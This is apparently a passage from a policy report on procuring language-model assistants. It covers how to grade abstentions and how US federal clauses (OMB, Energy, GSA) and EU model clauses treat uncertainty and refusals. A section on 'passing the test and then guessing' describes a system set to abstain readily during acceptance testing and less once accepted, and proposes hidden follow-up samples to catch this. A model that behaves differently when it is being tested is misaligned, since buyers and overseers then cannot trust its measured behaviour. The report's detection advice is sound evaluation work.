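Graders should classify each response as an answer, an abstention, a policy refusal or a technical failure before they see the answer key, and without knowing which vendor produced it. They may notice that a question lacks a necessary fact, but they shouldn't be given a label for whether the system should have abstained. AbstentionBench gave its automated judge such a label. The judge's instructions warned that the label could be wrong, but having it may still have led the judge to read a vague response as an abstention.

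The definition of abstention matters as much as the blinding. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) instructed its judge to treat "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention. By that standard, "Assuming your savings are below the limit, you qualify" could count as an abstention, but under the illustrative clause it is an answer with a caveat.

For the benefits assistant, a grader can check whether the response gives an outcome the resident could act on. "I'm not certain, but you probably qualify" counts as an answer because the resident could act on it. If an abstention includes a partial finding, such as that the resident meets the income limit, the grader should check that finding too.

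The grader should see only what the resident would see. AbstentionBench found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. When the judge also read the working, it found more abstentions, but more of them were false. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also found that models could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without saying so. This hidden information may help a developer improve the system, but it doesn't help a resident who receives a wrong answer.

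AbstentionBench tested three models as judges against human labels. Its researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, discussed every disagreement, and used half of the labels for the final comparison. All three models were 88% or 89% accurate, but they made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it labelled as abstentions were real ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 77% and 96%.

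Either judge could make Vendor B fail. If these rates applied to the city's test, Llama would recognise about 149 of Vendor B's 180 abstentions and GPT-4o about 139. Even with a few false positives, the measured abstention rate would be roughly 75% with Llama or 70% with GPT-4o, instead of the true 90%. But 200 responses are few enough for people to grade. Since Peng's team agreed on the type of response at a rate of only 0.76, two people should grade each response and a third should settle disagreements.

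A vendor can make grading easier by having the system mark its abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model trained to signal abstention with a fixed "I don't know", which software can detect by exact match. A commercial product could record a status such as "answered" or "needs information". Graders would still have to check the text, because a system could record "needs information" and also give the resident a guess.

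### How biometric tests count non-answers

Fingerprint and face recognition systems also produce non-answers, because some scans are too poor to use. The ISO/IEC standard defines separate rates for these. The **failure-to-enrol rate** is the share of attempts to register a person that don't produce a usable record. The **failure-to-acquire rate** is the share of later scans from which the system can't extract usable features.

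The standard then uses two error rates. The **false non-match rate** covers only completed comparisons, and is the share in which the system fails to match a person with their own record. The **false reject rate** is the share of genuine users whom the system turns away for any reason, including a failed scan. If each user gets one attempt,

false reject rate = failure-to-acquire rate + (1 − failure-to-acquire rate) × false non-match rate.

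If a biometric reader can't use 10% of genuine users' scans and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, it turns away 11.8% of those users. Its false non-match rate is still 2%, because that rate excludes unusable scans, so a buyer who saw only that figure would underestimate how many users are turned away.

The same calculation works for answerable questions. Vendor B declines 12.5% of them and gets 8.6% of the rest wrong, so 20% of residents who ask an answerable question don't get a right answer from the system. For Vendor A, the figure is 15%. The city needs this combined rate to estimate how much work remains for staff, and it also needs the error rate among answers to judge how far residents can trust them.

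ISO/IEC also requires testers to calculate the failure-to-acquire and matching error rates at the same quality threshold and to report the settings. A stricter threshold rejects more scans but makes the remaining comparisons more accurate. Without a similar rule, Vendor B could advertise the 2% error rate on its 400 most confident answers together with the 100% coverage it achieves by answering every question.

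The analogy stops at unanswerable questions. A failed scan always inconveniences a genuine user, whereas an abstention may be the best possible response.

### The dispute over "inconclusive" firearms results

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. They report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result. Researchers have argued for years about how to count inconclusive results.

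A similar dispute about handwriting shows why the denominator matters. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) discusses a study in which examiners compared samples by different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions. The study reported a false positive rate of 3.1%. Leaving out the inconclusive decisions reduces the denominator to 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), whose study it was, responded in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive decisions as neither errors nor correct answers and had also reported the rate he preferred.

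The difference is larger for Vendor B, which abstains more often. Its error rate is 8% if the city includes abstentions in the total but doesn't count them as errors, 11.1% if it leaves them out of the total, and 36% if it counts them as errors.

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that an inconclusive decision can itself be correct or incorrect. They proposed using an expert panel or the consensus of examiners to decide which comparisons should be called inconclusive, according to Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. Critics replied that two bullets either came from the same gun or didn't, and that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result asserts neither. Examiners who agree with each other are consistent but may still be wrong.

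Twins avoid most of this problem. The city knows that a twin has no answer because it removed the necessary fact, so it can mark an abstention as correct without a vote. Caseworkers may still disagree about whether the rules settle a resident's own question. The city can send disputed questions to the independent reviewer or leave them out of the test.

Swofford and colleagues, who work at NIST, recommend reporting every outcome instead of reducing the results to two error rates. By those two rates, they note, a method that always returns "inconclusive" would look perfect. The equivalent table for the two vendors is:

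| Vendor and type of question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, 800 answerable | 680 | 120 | 0 |
| Vendor A, 200 unanswerable | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Vendor B, 800 answerable | 640 | 60 | 100 |
| Vendor B, 200 unanswerable | 0 | 20 | 180 |

The city can use this table to calculate all four of its measures, as well as a score with any error penalty it chooses. If a vendor supplies only an error rate, the buyer can't choose how heavily to penalize errors.

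The city should also produce the table for each class of question and each language. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* found that rates of inconclusive results differed sharply between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners also reached inconclusive results more often when the items came from different sources. An overall abstention rate could similarly hide the fact that a system declines far more questions in Spanish than in English.

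### Passing the test and then guessing

Firearms examiners may also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center slipped mock evidence into its normal casework, but examiners sometimes recognised it. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports an analysis by Scurich and colleagues which found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to report "inconclusive" when they had spotted a test. Only three of the 11 examiners showed this pattern for each type of evidence. Other researchers dispute the conclusions, and the journal is investigating concerns about the paper. The result is weak evidence about examiners in general, but examiners who spot a test have a clear incentive to report "inconclusive", because that answer can't count as a false match.

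A vendor has the same incentive if the acceptance test penalises errors but the vendor later earns more by resolving more cases. It can set the system to abstain readily until the city accepts it, then make it abstain less. In *Abstention is not Refusal*, one internal adjustment raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on three sets of questions that called for it, and the reverse adjustment cut it to 8% or less. Most vendors have simpler controls, such as the system's instructions or a confidence threshold. They may also have an innocent reason to change them, such as complaints that the assistant asks too many questions.

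A second hidden sample can detect the change. The city writes 400 twins, uses 200 in the acceptance test, and submits the other 200 through ordinary user accounts during the first few weeks of live use, before it makes the final payment. If the system's true abstention rate hadn't changed, a drop from 180 abstentions in the first sample to 160 in the second would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 50 questions in the second sample, the same drop from 90% to 80% would be much weaker evidence of a change.

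The second sample also shows whether the vendor has tuned the system to the first. A vendor with logs of the acceptance test could correct the system's responses to those 200 questions without improving its responses to similar ones. If the two samples are equally difficult, a high score on the old questions and a low score on the new ones suggests such tuning.

The hidden questions have to look like real ones. One Houston examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed case. Two hundred well-punctuated questions arriving in one afternoon would be just as easy to spot, so the city should keep residents' spelling mistakes and spread the questions across days and accounts. Houston gave examiners a gift card for identifying a test and charged them a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real case. The city could make a similar offer to its vendor and rewrite the types of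 question the vendor identifies.

The system will hand off some hidden questions to caseworkers. The city should keep a private list of these questions so that it can remove them from the vendor's bill and tell caseworkers not to try to call back residents who don't exist.

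## What do US federal contracts now require about uncertainty and refusals?

A US federal agency buying a language model has to start from White House text, whereas the city in the benefits example can write its own definitions, tests and targets. Since December 2025, new federal contracts for these models have had to address the principle that a model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is the closest thing to a federal duty to abstain, although a model can often meet it by adding a caveat to an answer.

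### From an executive order to contract terms

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order is mainly about political bias, and it set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating responses to favour ideological dogmas.

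The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued them in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to include contract requirements on both principles in every new solicitation or order for a large language model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend them. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, to models under free open-source licences or to AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

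Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

| Required item | What it could tell a buyer about abstention |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the vendor forbids, and so where to expect policy refusals |
| Model, system or data card | Known risks and benchmark scores, which may or may not cover abstention |
| Resources for users, such as tutorials | How users should phrase questions and check answers |
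| A way for users to send feedback | Little in advance, and a general inbox is enough |

Vendor A, whose system answers all 200 unanswerable questions in the benefits example, could supply all four.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and two of the optional requests relate directly to abstention. The agency can ask for the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), particularly the instructions on how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. These would show whether the vendor has told the model to ask for a missing fact or always give its best answer. The agency can also ask for benchmark scores that compare the model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

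The choice between those four measures can change which vendor looks better. Both vendors have an accuracy of zero on the 200 unanswerable questions, because no answer to them can be right. Vendor B's 180 abstentions improve its score only if the measure gives credit for them, as a measure of honesty might. WildBench's grading scale suggests that a measure of helpfulness could even favour Vendor A. An agency should therefore ask how the benchmark scores "I don't know" before it compares the results. It can then use the figures to choose between bidders if its solicitation includes a suitable evaluation factor.

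Vought also told agencies to identify relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A material requirement is important enough that a vendor can lose the contract or its payment for failing to meet it. The stated purpose is to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified. This provision refers to "(a) and (b)", which appear to be the two lists of documents and other information. If so, a vendor that withholds its system prompt after an agency has required it may be at more immediate risk of losing the contract or payment than one whose model makes up answers.

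Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may not be able to obtain the developer's system prompt. Vought acknowledges this and advises agencies to take it into account. A reseller can still disclose the instructions and filters it has added, and the memorandum lists this disclosure among the things agencies may request.

### The Department of Energy clause

A contract can omit a duty to acknowledge uncertainty that appears in the policy behind it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter of 8 May telling the department's contracting officers how to apply OMB's memorandum. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, except the contracts for managing and operating the department's sites. The officers must put an attached clause, dated April 2026, into new contracts.

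The letter's definition of truth-seeking includes "acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory". But the vendor signs the clause, so it is bound by the clause's definition, under which truth-seeking means that the system is "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

A vendor can document a system's limitations in a manual without making the system acknowledge uncertainty when it answers a particular question. If the manual warns that the system is unreliable on appeal deadlines, for example, the system could still invent a deadline for a resident without breaching the definition. The clause also requires the vendor to warn users clearly about such weaknesses, but MyCity's chatbot kept giving wrong answers even though its page carried a warning.

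The department can also rely on other parts of the clause. The vendor may not design the system in a way that obscures or misrepresents "the limits of the system's reliability", and a contracting officer could argue that a made-up answer stated confidently does that. The vendor also warrants that it has used reasonable processes to promote grounded outputs, including safeguards against fabricated content. Abstention is one such safeguard, though the vendor can choose others. If the department reports repeated or systemic inaccuracies, the vendor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, and a configuration change may be enough.

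The clause also narrows one of OMB's optional requests. OMB suggested comparing a model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The department's vendors must keep records of "tests of ambiguous versus straightforward prompts for ideological neutrality" and supply them on request. Such a test could reveal that a model takes a political side when a question is ambiguous, but it would probably not detect a system that guesses at a resident's savings, because the guess favours no party or ideology.

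The letter also tells contracting officers to set "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". An accuracy threshold set as a share of all questions will reward guessing, as the city's 65% requirement does. But officers could equally define performance by the error rate among answers, the warranted abstention rate and the over-abstention rate.

The remedies are stronger than the duty they enforce. The department is obliged to accept and pay for deliverables only if the vendor complies with the principles. If the department finds a material failure, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for the vendor to carry out a corrective plan, which may include further testing or redoing the work. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment for the affected deliverables, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the vendor's past-performance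 evaluation or pursue other remedies, including termination.

To use any of these remedies when a system guesses, the department would first have to show a breach. The vendor could reply that its system is "oriented toward" accuracy and that its manual describes the errors. To avoid this argument, the department could add the letter's phrase about uncertainty to the clause, with a measurable target.

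### Three versions of the GSA clause

The clause of the General Services Administration (GSA) is likely to reach more buyers than the Energy Department's. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends it for government-wide contracts, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, from which other agencies order. GSA published drafts of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026 and released the final text at the end of September. The main terms changed as follows:

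| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases of language models, or of products in which one is a material feature, that handle government data |
| Policy refusals | Forbidden if based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No ban reported |
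| Acknowledging uncertainty | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure it | Vendor must "ensure" it | Vendor uses "reasonable efforts" on factual responses "and must acknowledge uncertainty" |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must reveal them if it cites bias to justify adverse action | Automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses |
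| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Notice of changes that make the system less truthful | Within seven days of identifying them | Within seven days, or as soon as practicable for unplanned or emergency changes | Within seven days |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

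The March column comes from GSA's own draft. The June column comes from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a comparison of the two drafts by the law firm Jenner & Block. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop, quotes the main provisions of the final text.

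The June draft relaxed many terms but tightened the one on the Unbiased AI Principles. It removed the phrase "commercial efforts", so a vendor could no longer defend itself by pointing to normal commercial practice. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others then objected to the principles, among other terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to the principles by name, but kept the words about uncertainty.

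GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules ahead of formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, is the memorandum that governs these deviations. It lets contracting officers use new text immediately and requires them to use it from its effective date, which for this clause was 19 October 2026. They may also add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include the clause in a 6 November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or, after another round of public comment, adopts the text as a formal rule.

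The seven-day notice could help protect abstention. A vendor must tell the government about a material change that materially degrades the "performance or truthfulness of outputs". If Vendor B switched off abstention, it would give more than four times as many wrong answers, which most people would call less truthful, but also a few more right ones. A vendor that judged its system by accuracy would see a slight improvement and might not report the change. An agency can prevent this by agreeing with the vendor beforehand that a rise in the error rate among answers, or a fall in the warranted abstention rate, counts as a degradation.

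The cap on decommissioning costs limits what the agency can recover from the vendor after ending an order. If the agency cancels a $400,000 order for cause and spends $150,000 removing the system, the vendor owes at most $100,000. This liability gives the vendor a reason to avoid termination, but does little to deter errors too minor to justify it. A price that deducts $1 for each wrong answer penalizes minor errors too.

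### Do "reasonable efforts" cover the duty to acknowledge uncertainty?

The sentence about uncertainty in the final text is awkwardly structured. It begins by stating that the contractor "must use reasonable efforts" in designing, training and configuring the model to answer factual questions, then mentions prioritising accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and ends "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

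The second "must" suggests a separate, unqualified duty. On that reading, every failure to acknowledge uncertainty is a breach. Vendor B's system, which abstains on 90% of the unanswerable questions, would breach the clause 20 times in 1,000 questions if its answers contained no caveats.

However, the subject of that second "must" is the contractor, and the model is what responds to users. It therefore makes more sense to read acknowledging uncertainty as one of the things the contractor has to design, train and configure the model to do, and "reasonable efforts" would then apply to it too. Read literally, the sentence would require the company itself to acknowledge uncertainty, which it could try to do in a manual, as under the Energy Department's clause.

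The history of the text supports this second reading. In the March draft, "the AI system" was the subject of "must acknowledge uncertainty", and "commercial efforts" qualified the whole passage. GSA seems to have shortened the passage but kept the old verb. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also treats "reasonable efforts" as covering the duty in a summary of the final clause. But GSA removed the qualifier altogether in June, so it knew how to write an unqualified duty, and a contracting officer could argue that the second "must" preserves part of that stricter version.

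The qualified reading is probably the better one, but it still gives the agency something to enforce. A vendor whose system answers everything could hardly claim reasonable efforts if a simple instruction would have made it abstain more often. GPT-5-mini's results in the *Nature* article show how much a vendor can control through instructions. What is reasonable may also depend on the vendor's role. A model's developer can train it to abstain, but a reseller may only be able to write instructions, choose the documents and set a confidence threshold.

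Either reading leaves two larger gaps. One is that a model can attach a caveat about uncertainty to an answer that a resident still relies on. For questions where such an answer would be harmful, the contract has to require the system to request the missing fact before answering.

The other gap is that the duty depends on the state of "reliable information", not on the information the system has. Suppose an agency's published rules clearly state an appeal deadline, but the system fails to find the page and invents a date. It hasn't breached the duty, because there was no gap in the reliable information to acknowledge. At most, it has breached the separate requirement to prioritise accuracy. Yet it ought to have abstained, because it had no adequate grounds for an answer. A contract could close this gap by referring to uncertainty in the information "available to the system", while counting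 an abstention that follows a failed search as an over-abstention, as in the illustrative clause.

### How a ban on refusals could suppress abstention

The March draft would have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA was targeting vendors' usage rules, but the draft didn't define a discretionary policy, and many abstentions also depend on a choice by the vendor.

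Suppose a vendor sets its benefits assistant to answer eligibility questions only when it is at least 85% likely to be right, a threshold no law requires. If the assistant declines a question at 80%, an agency that wanted an answer could call the threshold a discretionary policy and the abstention a forbidden refusal. The vendor could reasonably reply that "data outputs" in the draft include responses, so a message asking for the missing fact is itself an output. But that defence wouldn't rebut a claim that the system refused to conduct an analysis.

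The draft also banned refusals absolutely but required only commercial efforts to acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor unsure how an agency would classify an abstention would therefore have been safer letting the system answer, because declining a question might breach the contract outright, while a wrong answer might show that the vendor's efforts had fallen short.

The way vendors complied could have added to the problem. The draft didn't require them to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numerical values it learns in training, so the obvious tools were instructions and filters. An instruction never to decline a government request would discourage policy refusals and could also discourage "I don't know". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found both shared and distinct features in the two behaviours. Its findings suggest that a careful developer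 could reduce one without the other, but that a crude change might affect both. GSA dropped the ban before the clause took effect, so these predictions are untested.

A single sentence could have removed most of the risk, for example: "The System may decline when it lacks the information needed for a reliable answer, if it states what is missing." A vendor could exploit that exception by having its system cite missing information when the real obstacle was the vendor's usage rules. The agency can test for this by supplying whatever the system asked for. If the system has the savings figure and every relevant rule but still declines, lack of information is no longer a credible reason.

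Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to document cases in which commercial models decline government-relevant queries, to help vendors comment on the draft and defend themselves later. If the record separated refusals caused by usage rules from those caused by missing information, agencies could also use it to see which problem was more common before anyone wrote a rule against refusals.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

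GSA published the March draft soon after a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a reported ultimatum that Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful purposes". The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions.

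The government has a serious case. Congress, the courts and senior officials decide what an agency may lawfully do, and the public can hold at least some of them to account. A vendor that can block lawful work has a veto that no public body gave it. In practice, an agency could come to depend on a model and then discover, during urgent work, that the vendor's rules exclude the task. Rules written for the general public may also suit government work badly. A fraud investigator, for instance, may need a detailed explanation of how a fraud works.

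Vendors can reply that a lawful use may still be dangerous, and that a company should be free to decline to supply AI for it. The agency can then buy from someone else, if it learns of the restrictions in time. OMB's memorandum helps by requiring agencies to request the vendor's acceptable use policy and allowing them to ask which types of output the vendor's filters restrict. The June draft of the GSA clause moved in the same direction by limiting the government's licence to the work defined in the contract and the commercially available features needed for it.

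None of these arguments justifies a ban on abstention. A system that asks how much a resident has in savings isn't overruling the agency's decision to run a benefits programme. Vendor rules based on reliability are harder to classify. If a company forbids the use of its model in autonomous weapons because it considers the model too unreliable, its reason resembles the reason for abstaining. But the rule excludes the whole activity, whatever information the model has in a particular case, so it is still a policy restriction. The agency and the vendor should negotiate it openly before the purchase.

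The litigation concerns the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which a federal appeals court upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

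The dispute was about permitted uses, so the rulings give little guidance on what a system should do when it lacks information. The majority's concern about a vendor's influence could still affect who controls abstention. A vendor that can change a system's instructions remotely can make it decline more or fewer questions without the agency's consent. To guard against this, an agency could keep control of the instructions and the confidence threshold. OMB's list of optional requests includes customisable system instructions, so an agency can ask about such controls before it buys.

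### Undisclosed tests and disputed facts

Under the March draft, the government could assess a vendor's system at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose the data or methods. If an agency suspends a system for performing badly on an undisclosed test, the vendor may not know whether the system guessed too often, abstained too often or gave a political opinion, and the first two problems call for opposite changes.

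Agencies have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the scoring rule. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to reveal its benchmarks or methods if it cited bias as the basis for adverse action. That disclosure would have come too late to help a vendor configure its system before the test. An agency could instead publish the scoring rule at the start, then disclose a few failed questions after the test and replace them in later tests.

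A vendor also needs to know what the government is looking for. The final text allows assessments of "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what this meant. She agreed that the government should test models for bias, but wanted requirements that contractors and the public could understand. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles, which she called "unworkable" technically and contractually.

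Even the duty to acknowledge uncertainty could become political, because someone has to decide which information is reliable. Suppose a user asks whether a tax cut created jobs, and the studies disagree. A model that reports only one result has failed to mention contradictory information, but an official who considers one group of studies unreliable may also complain about a model that reports the disagreement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, warned that an administration could interpret the accuracy and uncertainty requirements broadly to advance a political agenda. But he thought the shorter final text left less room for this than earlier versions.

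The risk is smaller when the contract lists the sources. For a benefits assistant, the agency's current rules are the reliable information, and a caseworker can check whether they contain the answer. If two rules conflict, the caseworker can show the vendor both. A general-purpose assistant for policy analysts has no such list, so its contract would need worked examples of questions where the model should report disagreement.

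A more fundamental objection is that a language model can't judge truth at all. It generates text from patterns in its training data and the material it receives, and it often can't independently check which of two conflicting sources is right. A vendor therefore can't promise that every answer will be true, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives theoretical reasons to expect some errors after the first stage of training.

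This objection is much weaker against the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. To abstain when a question omits the resident's savings, a system only has to recognise that the rules depend on that figure, not know whether the resident is entitled. It can also report that two income limits differ without deciding which is correct. Today's models do this imperfectly, as their overconfidence in the open-rubric experiment showed, but an agency can measure how often they succeed by testing them on unanswerable twins. Acknowledging uncertainty may be easier to test than anything else the executive order includes in truth-seeking.

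### What an agency still has to specify

Neither OMB's memorandum nor the Energy Department's clause sets a minimum rate at which a system must acknowledge uncertainty, supplies a set of unanswerable questions, limits over-abstention, states a penalty for errors, or specifies where a declined question should go. The provisions of the GSA clause that FedScoop and the law firms describe don't do any of this either.

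Without a limit on over-abstention, a system that declined every question would fully comply with the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The GSA clause would let the agency suspend the system at any time, but the agency would have no agreed figure to show that the vendor had failed. A vendor could also build a system as cautious as Vendor B's and still not know whether 90% warranted abstention was good enough.

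Agencies can add the missing terms without waiting for new rules. An agency can request the optional information on ambiguous questions in a solicitation and make the results an evaluation factor. Energy Department officers, who are instructed to set performance thresholds, can include limits on errors and on both kinds of abstention. The GSA clause lets the government assess "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to include performance on a hidden set of unanswerable questions.

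The agency will find it difficult to attach a consequence to a poor test result short of suspension or termination. The right to run a test doesn't include a pass mark, and the vendor may object if the agency sets one after seeing the results. The agency therefore needs to put the targets, and any deductions from the price, in the statement of work before the vendor signs. It should keep these terms separate from the standard clause, which may be hard to alter. The March draft let the parties revise some of its provisions in an individual order, but not the principles. The June draft required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

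## What do other governments' guidance and model clauses say?

The US federal principle mentions uncertainty, but the guidance and model clauses available to public buyers elsewhere mostly call for accuracy, testing and human oversight, and leave the buyer to decide whether answering "I don't know" counts for or against a system.

Four documents are detailed enough to compare. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body can attach to its own contract. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract for AI that the seller runs as a cloud service. The Japanese Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) is a guideline that national ministries must follow when they buy and use generative AI. The Open Contracting Partnership's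 *Best practices in AI procurement* is a cheat sheet for state agencies.

| Text | Must the system signal uncertainty? | Is there an accuracy figure? | Does it count abstentions? | Can the buyer test? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission clauses | No | The buyer fills in a blank annex | No | It can require the vendor to test in the buyer's environment, and can audit | The vendor must fix defects by a deadline or be in default |
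| Digital Transformation Agency template | Not in the testing or oversight terms | The buyer can set one in its specification | Not in the testing terms | Yes | The buyer can terminate after a failed acceptance test |
| Digital Agency guideline | No | The buyer defines "expected quality" | No | Officials must test before release | Officials report harmful errors; the contract sets the vendor's duties |
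| Open Contracting Partnership cheat sheet | No | No, but it recommends performance benchmarks | No | It recommends a paid pilot | Penalties for missed service levels |

Two other well-known texts are more general. The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including knowing AI's limitations and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a process for public buyers that runs from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Neither is a set of contract terms, so a buyer would have to turn the advice into clauses to hold a vendor to it.

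### The blank accuracy annex in the EU clauses

The EU clauses are voluntary. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates their publication to 5 March 2025, and a disclaimer in the document says it doesn't reflect an official position of the Commission. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk and a commentary on how to use both versions.

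Article 8 requires the vendor to ensure that the system achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy". For the level and the metrics, it refers to Annex G, which contains a single instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 update left this article almost unchanged from the first edition of 2023, adding only a cross-reference to the EU's AI Act. The criticism is fair, because a small public body is likely to need the most help with this part. But the blank lets the buyer choose its own measures. If the city in the benefits example wrote "65% of all questions" in Annex G, it would accept Vendor A and reject Vendor B. It could instead set limits on wrong answers and on both kinds of abstention.

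A buyer that wants to do this can also use two other annexes. Annex C requires the vendor's technical documentation to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate, so the buyer can ask why a metric scores an abstention the same as a made-up answer. Annex D requires the instructions for use to state the expected level of accuracy and "any clearly known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A vendor that knows its system tends to guess when a resident leaves out their savings should disclose that in those instructions.

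The clauses follow Articles 13 (instructions for use), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy) of the AI Act, none of which requires a system to abstain. These articles apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the eligibility rules may fall outside this category, but one that tells residents whether they qualify is closer to it.

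Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer that relies on the Act alone has to check which date applies to its system, but a vendor that signs the clauses owes the same duties under the contract whichever date applies.

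### Filling in the annex

The following entry for Annex G is the author's illustration. It uses the targets worked out earlier for Vendor B's stricter setting and the same definitions of answers and abstentions.

> **Annex G – Levels of accuracy.** For questions about eligibility and amounts, the AI System must (a) be wrong in no more than 6% of the answers it gives; (b) abstain on no more than 28% of answerable questions; and (c) abstain on at least 90% of unanswerable questions. An abstention does not count as a wrong answer, and an answer with a caveat counts as an answer. These are the prior defined metrics for the tests in article 2. The AI System does not satisfy the agreed conditions for Delivery until it meets all three levels on questions that the Public Organisation has written and kept secret.

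Vendor A would fail (a), because 32% of its answers are wrong, and (c), because it never abstains. A system that always abstained would fail (b).

The last two sentences connect the annex to the rest of the clauses. Article 2 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the buyer has to name its metrics before the tests begin. The buyer can also use the phrase "probabilistic thresholds" to require a confidence bound.

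The clauses define Delivery as the time when the vendor informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. Without the added sentence about Delivery, a vendor could write its own test, leave out unanswerable questions and announce that the system had passed. After Delivery, the vendor must keep the system compliant until the contract ends, so the three levels continue to apply.

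The buyer can use Annex F, which is for human oversight measures, to specify where declined cases go. For example, the buyer could require the system to pass each abstention to a named team, along with whatever the resident has already typed. Annex F belongs to an optional paragraph, so the buyer has to include that paragraph as well.

### Who runs the test, and what happens if the system fails

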